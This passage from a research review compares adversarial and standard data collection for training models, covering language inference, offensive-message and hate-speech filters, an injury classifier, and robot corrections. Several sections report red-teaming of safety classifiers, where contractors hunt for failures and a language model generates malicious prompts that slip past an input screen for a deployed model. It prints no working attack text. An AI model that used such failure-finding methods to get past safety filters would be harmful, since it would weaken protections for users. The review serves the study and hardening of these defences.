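It is also unclear how long the dynamic arm would have kept improving. Wallace and colleagues stopped at twenty rounds because accuracy on their validation sets was levelling off. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that progress can stall after only three rounds. They assume that writers find all of a model's errors, that each new training mix combines the original data with the errors found so far, and that every new model has an error rate of at most ε on its mix. The final answer is a majority vote among the models.

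The first few rounds help a lot. Suppose the first model gets ε = 2% of all inputs wrong, and those inputs make up half of the second training mix. If the second model errs on at most 2% of the mix, it errs on at most 4% of those inputs. Both models therefore fail together on at most 0.08% of all inputs. A vote among three models is wrong only where at least two fail, so its error rate is on the order of ε² instead of ε.

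More rounds don't guarantee a better model. Each new batch of errors makes the earlier batches a smaller share of the training data, so a later model can meet its target while getting examples wrong that earlier models got right. Shirali and colleagues showed that for some distributions of inputs, the error rate remains on the order of ε² no matter how many rounds follow. Wrong labels make the outcome worse, because the collected data concentrates on the mislabelled examples.

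This doesn't contradict the improvement that Wallace and colleagues saw after round three. The theory describes the worst case and treats each round as a complete search for the model's errors, whereas 550 sentences reveal only a few of them. Twenty small rounds may amount to only two or three of the theory's rounds. The theory is still a reason to check labels as strictly as Wallace and colleagues did.

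### Beyond the ten paragraphs

Every result in favour of the dynamic arm comes from the ten paragraphs its writers worked on. Wallace and colleagues also tested the final models on MultiNLI's mismatched test set and on HANS, which tests whether models assume a sentence is entailed whenever it shares most of its words with the passage. All three models and the starting model had similar accuracy on both tests. Twenty rounds of dynamic collection gave no measurable advantage on other texts and did no visible harm. The HANS result is particularly disappointing because the dynamic set contained fewer of the examples that encourage this shortcut.

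About 7,000 examples on ten paragraphs may be too few to change how a model handles inference in general when it has already trained on around a million other examples. Adversarial NLI is much larger and draws on over 10,000 passages, and its results on other texts are more encouraging.

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) replaced some of MultiNLI with Adversarial NLI, keeping the total at 393,000 examples, and tested RoBERTa on datasets from other sources. They did the same with FEVER, which helps check whether any extra Wikipedia-based data would have the same effect.

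| Test | MultiNLI alone | With Adversarial NLI | With FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5 | 67.8 | 66.8 |
| HANS | 78.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| QNLI | 52.7 | 68.7 | 56.7 |
| Winograd NLI | 56.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 |
| Natural Questions NLI | 62.3 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.7 | 72.3 | 58.4 |

Adversarial NLI raised five of the six scores, two of them substantially, and FEVER did not produce similar gains. This is the best evidence in language inference that adversarial data can help on other texts. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the collection method, because Adversarial NLI also differs from MultiNLI in its passages, workers and text length. More than half of the total gain comes from QNLI, where the model trained on MultiNLI alone was barely better than chance.

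Similar gains are possible without anyone having to fool a model. Liu and colleagues found MultiNLI examples on which a model's predictions fluctuated during training, had GPT-3 write new ones with the same pattern, and paid people to label and revise them. Swapping in about 103,000 of the new examples raised all six scores above those of the Adversarial NLI mixture.

Adversarial data brought no general gain on out-of-domain tests in either the twenty-round study or the randomized question-answering study by Kaushik and colleagues. The training sets performed about equally in the twenty-round study, and standard data was usually better in the question-answering study. The results differed on ordinary questions about familiar kinds of text, where standard data kept its lead in question answering but lost it in language inference after the first few rounds.

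The number of rounds could explain the difference in results, since Kaushik and colleagues ran only one, and standard data also did better after one round of the inference study. The amount of data alone doesn't explain it, because the question-answering sets built with BERT in the loop had about 11,300 training questions each, more than any arm of the inference study collected in twenty rounds. Those questions covered 3,412 passages, or about three per passage, compared with about 700 examples per paragraph in the inference study. Writers of standard data have little opportunity to repeat themselves in three questions, so a large dataset spread over many passages may never reach the point where adversarial collection produces better training data.

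Retraining the model can't be the whole explanation, because the static arm also beat the standard arm in the end. The two studies also differed in several other ways at once. Kaushik and colleagues asked people to mark answers and checked a fifth of the examples, while Wallace and colleagues asked people to judge entailment and checked every example. For their tests, Kaushik and colleagues held out questions from their own crowd workers, while Wallace and colleagues used examples written by specialists, some of whom had published on the shortcuts that inference models take. Such specialists may write examples that resemble adversarial ones even without a model to test them on, which would favour the adversarial arms.

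## Hate speech, safety classifiers and robots: training on observed failures

Researchers paid people to write questions and inference sentences that would fool a model. With a content filter, some users try to get offensive messages past it in ordinary use. If those users write like the paid writers, a test made of new adversarial examples comes close to measuring how well the filter works in ordinary use. Robots fail without anyone trying to make them fail. One bad movement can leave a robot in a position that no training example covers, where it is likely to make another.

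### Offensive messages, with and without a model to fool

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, compared adversarial and standard data collection for training a filter for offensive messages. They first trained BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the model marked as safe. After every 1,000 messages, the researchers retrained the model, and later messages had to get past both the first model and the latest one. They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who did not have to get past a model. Both sets also included nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one.

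The table shows F1 scores for filters trained on the Wikipedia comments alone or together with one of the new sets. F1 combines the share of offensive messages that a filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are offensive.

| Test | Wikipedia only | With standard messages | With adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
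| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The zero is by design, since every adversarial message had fooled that model. Such selection doesn't explain the standard set's low score, because messages in the second and third rounds had to fool earlier models from the adversarial side, not models trained on standard messages. The adversarial model may still have an advantage from learning the habits of the workers who took part.

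The standard set did better on the other two tests, mainly because the adversarial model raised more false alarms. For every 100 offensive Wikipedia comments, the adversarial model caught 86 and wrongly flagged 35 harmless ones, while the model trained on standard messages caught 82 and wrongly flagged 18. Workers had tried only to get offensive messages past the filter, so the adversarial set contained no harmless messages that looked offensive. The researchers also tuned each model's alarm threshold on the kind of data it was trained on, which may have widened the gap.

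### Four rounds of hate speech

For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues paid 20 trained annotators £16 an hour to write hateful entries that a model might miss and harmless ones that it might flag. The first model was a RoBERTa trained on about 469,000 messages from 11 public datasets, and the researchers retrained the model between rounds. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled the disputed cases. The four rounds took four months and produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

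In the first round, 54.7% of the entries fooled the model. The share fell to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Annotators were getting better at the job, so these figures may understate the model's improvement. But from the second round on, half of the entries were edits, in which an annotator changed an existing entry as little as possible to reverse its label, for example by redirecting an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers, whereas they wrote the other entries against the live model. The published average over all four rounds, 36.6%, can be reproduced only by counting the edits. The later figures therefore include edits, and some of the early fall may come from that change.

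Vidgen and colleagues used *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) as an outside test. Its 29 tests target known weaknesses of hate speech filters, drawn from earlier research and interviews with people from civil society groups. Eighteen cover expressions of hate, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model in the loop to 95% for the fourth, which had trained on the first three rounds. The best filter tested in the original *HateCheck* paper reached 77%.

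The project clearly produced a much better filter by this measure, but no annotators wrote entries without a live model, so we can't tell whether the live model was responsible. The first model had learned from existing datasets with differing labels, while the fourth had also learned from trained people following one definition of hate. Vidgen and his colleague Zeerak Waseem worked on both the new dataset and HateCheck, so the two probably share that definition. The training data may therefore have moved closer to the test in its labeling, p(y|x), as well as in its inputs, p(x).

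In the second round, the researchers also gave annotators hints by listing 22 types of entry that a filter was likely to misclassify. They took these from published work on the weaknesses that HateCheck also measures, and Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes HateCheck a less independent test. They found 21 near-identical sentences in the two datasets, far too few to explain a 35-point gain, but a model can learn a type of sentence without seeing the exact wording.

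The edits probably helped too. After the first round, before any edits existed, the retrained model recognised 91% of HateCheck's hateful entries but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than its predecessor. Dinan and colleagues' adversarial model had the same weakness. The fourth model recognised 95% of the hateful entries and 93% of the harmless ones. By then the training data included many pairs of nearly identical entries, one hateful and one harmless, which make it harder for a model to rely on suspicious words alone.

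Vidgen and colleagues also trained a model on each round's data alone. The sets were similar in size, which allows a rough comparison. They tested each model on the test entries from round four and averaged its F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries. The model trained on round one scored 52.4, and those trained on rounds two, three and four scored 74.9, 73.2 and 69.6. The large jump came with round two, when the researchers introduced the edits and hints. They also replaced the model in the loop for that round, but replacing it twice more did not produce better training data by this measure.

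The annotators' habits affected the test scores too. Some annotators reused one sentence pattern with different group names, partly because it reliably fooled the model, until the researchers banned the practice. Scores were substantially lower on entries by annotators whose work was not in the training data, so the researchers took about half of each test set from such annotators.

### An injury filter and new attackers

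The annotators' success rate depends on their skill as well as on the model. An experiment at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research separated the two. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They trained the original version on 166,210 labelled passages of fan fiction with machine-written continuations. For the final version, they replaced about 18,900 of these with adversarial passages. Contractors wrote some of the adversarial passages unaided and others with a tool that suggested word changes. The rest were GPT-3 paraphrases of the unaided ones.

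Contractors then attacked the finished classifiers. Every working day, the researchers assigned each contractor a version at random, without telling them which it was. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, in a smaller experiment, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Most passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the training seems to have removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

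The amount of training data stayed the same, but its content changed in more than one way. Based on the published shares, about a third of the adversarial passages involved injuries, compared with a tenth of the ordinary ones. Some of the improvement could come from the additional passages about injuries. A comparison group of contractors who wrote about injuries without trying to fool a classifier would have shown how much.

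Adversarial training neither measurably helped nor harmed performance on ordinary inputs. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifiers trained with and without adversarial data each missed two of those. Both rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations because the researchers had chosen a very strict threshold. With so few misses to reduce, the test had little chance of showing a benefit. Even missing none would have been weak evidence of improvement, since the final classifier had about a one-in-seven chance of doing so with an unchanged miss rate.

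Ziegler and colleagues presented the doubled attack times as progress. A few months later, Ziegler was more critical in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under his username, dmz (2022). He wrote that the training had neither reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled stories nor eliminated the most blatant failures. But poor choices in the training process could explain this, so he didn't consider it a proper negative result.

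### Automated search for failures

Human attackers supply training data slowly, at 26 minutes per failure. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks automated the search for failures in a classifier that screens a language model's input for malicious prompts. A second language model generates malicious examples in rounds, and those the classifier misses can serve as starting points for the next round.

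No person writes examples to fool the classifier, so this is not adversarial collection as defined here. But the researchers could run the same generator with and without selecting for failures. Before the first round, they set aside about 1,000 prompts as a test set, which the generator never used. The original classifier was right on 82.1% of the test set, and the table shows its accuracy after retraining.

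| Starting points for the generator | Retrained after 5 rounds | Retrained after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| Original examples and missed ones | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Missed examples only | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Original examples, with automatic paraphrasing | 93.9% | 94.1% |

Selecting for failures produced most of the gain within five rounds, but after ten rounds plain generation was only about a point behind, a difference that could be chance in a test of this size. Automatic paraphrasing produced gains just as quickly without selecting for failures.

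The examples that fooled the classifier most often were not noticeably better for training. When Chen and colleagues combined paraphrasing with missed examples only, the original classifier's accuracy on the generated data fell to 31.8% by the tenth round, compared with 66.2% for paraphrasing alone. After retraining, the two methods gave almost the same held-out accuracy, at 94.2% and 94.1% respectively.

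The held-out prompts come from the same collection as the generator's original examples. They test whether the classifier learned more than the generator's quirks, but not how well it would perform on malicious prompts from a different source. Accuracy improved most on harmless prompts, so part of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms.

### Robots and their own mistakes

To teach a robot to fold clothes, an operator steers it remotely while a computer records the camera images and movements. The robot's control program, called a policy, learns to imitate these demonstrations. Things rarely go wrong for skilled operators, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover.

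This matters because mistakes can compound. Suppose a task takes T steps and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar states. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to unfamiliar states where every later step is also wrong. On average about half the steps remain after that first mistake, so the expected number of mistakes is roughly εT²/2. A policy that recovers at once makes only εT mistakes on average. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the worst case is about 5 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 for the policy that recovers. The robot's own errors have changed p(x), and ordinary demonstrations don't cover the new states.

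DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects training data in the states a robot reaches under its own policy. The policy controls the robot, and an operator takes over when something goes wrong, corrects it and hands control back. Researchers add the corrections to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. This resembles dynamic adversarial collection, except that the operator corrects failures without having to cause them. The failures therefore come from the policy's normal operation, whereas writers hunting for errors may collect ones that rarely occur in use. Bad labels are also easier to spot, because people can see whether the robot completed the task, such as folding a shirt.

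The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a clothes-folding study as evidence that corrections can keep helping when more demonstrations bring diminishing returns. In that study, *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot succeeded 34% of the time with 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% with 120 hours and 82% with 160 hours. In a separate experiment, three rounds of corrections raised success from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%.

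The second experiment started from a different policy, trained on 18,695 demonstrations of ten sub-tasks, rather than from the point where the first experiment levelled off. Two rounds of corrections only brought this policy to about the level that folding demonstrations alone had reached, but the third took it nine points beyond the best demonstration-only result. Xu and colleagues didn't try corrections on the 84% policy or extra folding demonstrations on the 58% one, so the results don't compare equal amounts of the two kinds of data.

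Their method also guards against the robot losing skills it already has, a risk similar to the one Bowman and Dahl saw in datasets made only of errors. Each round of training used as many expert demonstrations as corrected runs. The researchers split half of the corrections equally among the ten sub-tasks, 5% to each. They divided the other half in proportion to 1.05 − s, where s is the success rate on a sub-task.

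The successful parts of a run also seem worth keeping. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes two rounds of corrections on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. When the policy trained on complete corrected runs, average progress through the tasks rose from 6.8% to 50.7% and then 79.8%. When it trained on the operator's interventions alone, average progress reached only 69.8%. The complete runs also contain more data, which may explain some of the difference. Kaushik and colleagues' random set also beat their fooling set.

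Human corrections help only if the person giving them can do the task better than the policy. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes the winning solution to an online folding competition held that year. The winner found corrections of limited use in simulation. By the time his correction tool worked, the policy folded better than he did, because the simulated robot was so awkward to steer. On the real robot, corrections became one of the most useful parts of the project.

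Waiting for a policy to fail also takes time when failures are rare. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, instead used a program that slightly altered each command operators gave while recording demonstrations. The operators had to compensate, so the recordings contained many small recoveries. The program was trained during collection to help the task succeed. Early on it did this badly, and the researchers expected its errors to resemble those of a policy trained on the same data.

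The researchers compared this method with ordinary demonstrations and with random disturbances. Operators repeated the data collection five times for two of the tasks and nine times for the cubes, and each resulting policy was tested 20 times. The table shows average success rates for policies trained by imitation.

| Task | Ordinary demonstrations | Random disturbances | Learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
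| Pushing a cable through a port | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Removing a key from a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

Learned disturbances gave a clear gain over ordinary demonstrations on the cable and a smaller one on the cubes. The difference on the keyboard could easily be due to chance. All the tests used the same tasks as the demonstrations, so they don't show whether the recoveries would help with a new task.

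The learned disturbances may have worked better than the random ones because of their timing. In the cube task, nearly all failures happen while the robot is placing the cubes. Operators made most of their corrections for the learned disturbances during that stage, while many of their corrections for the random ones came after the robot had let go of the cubes.
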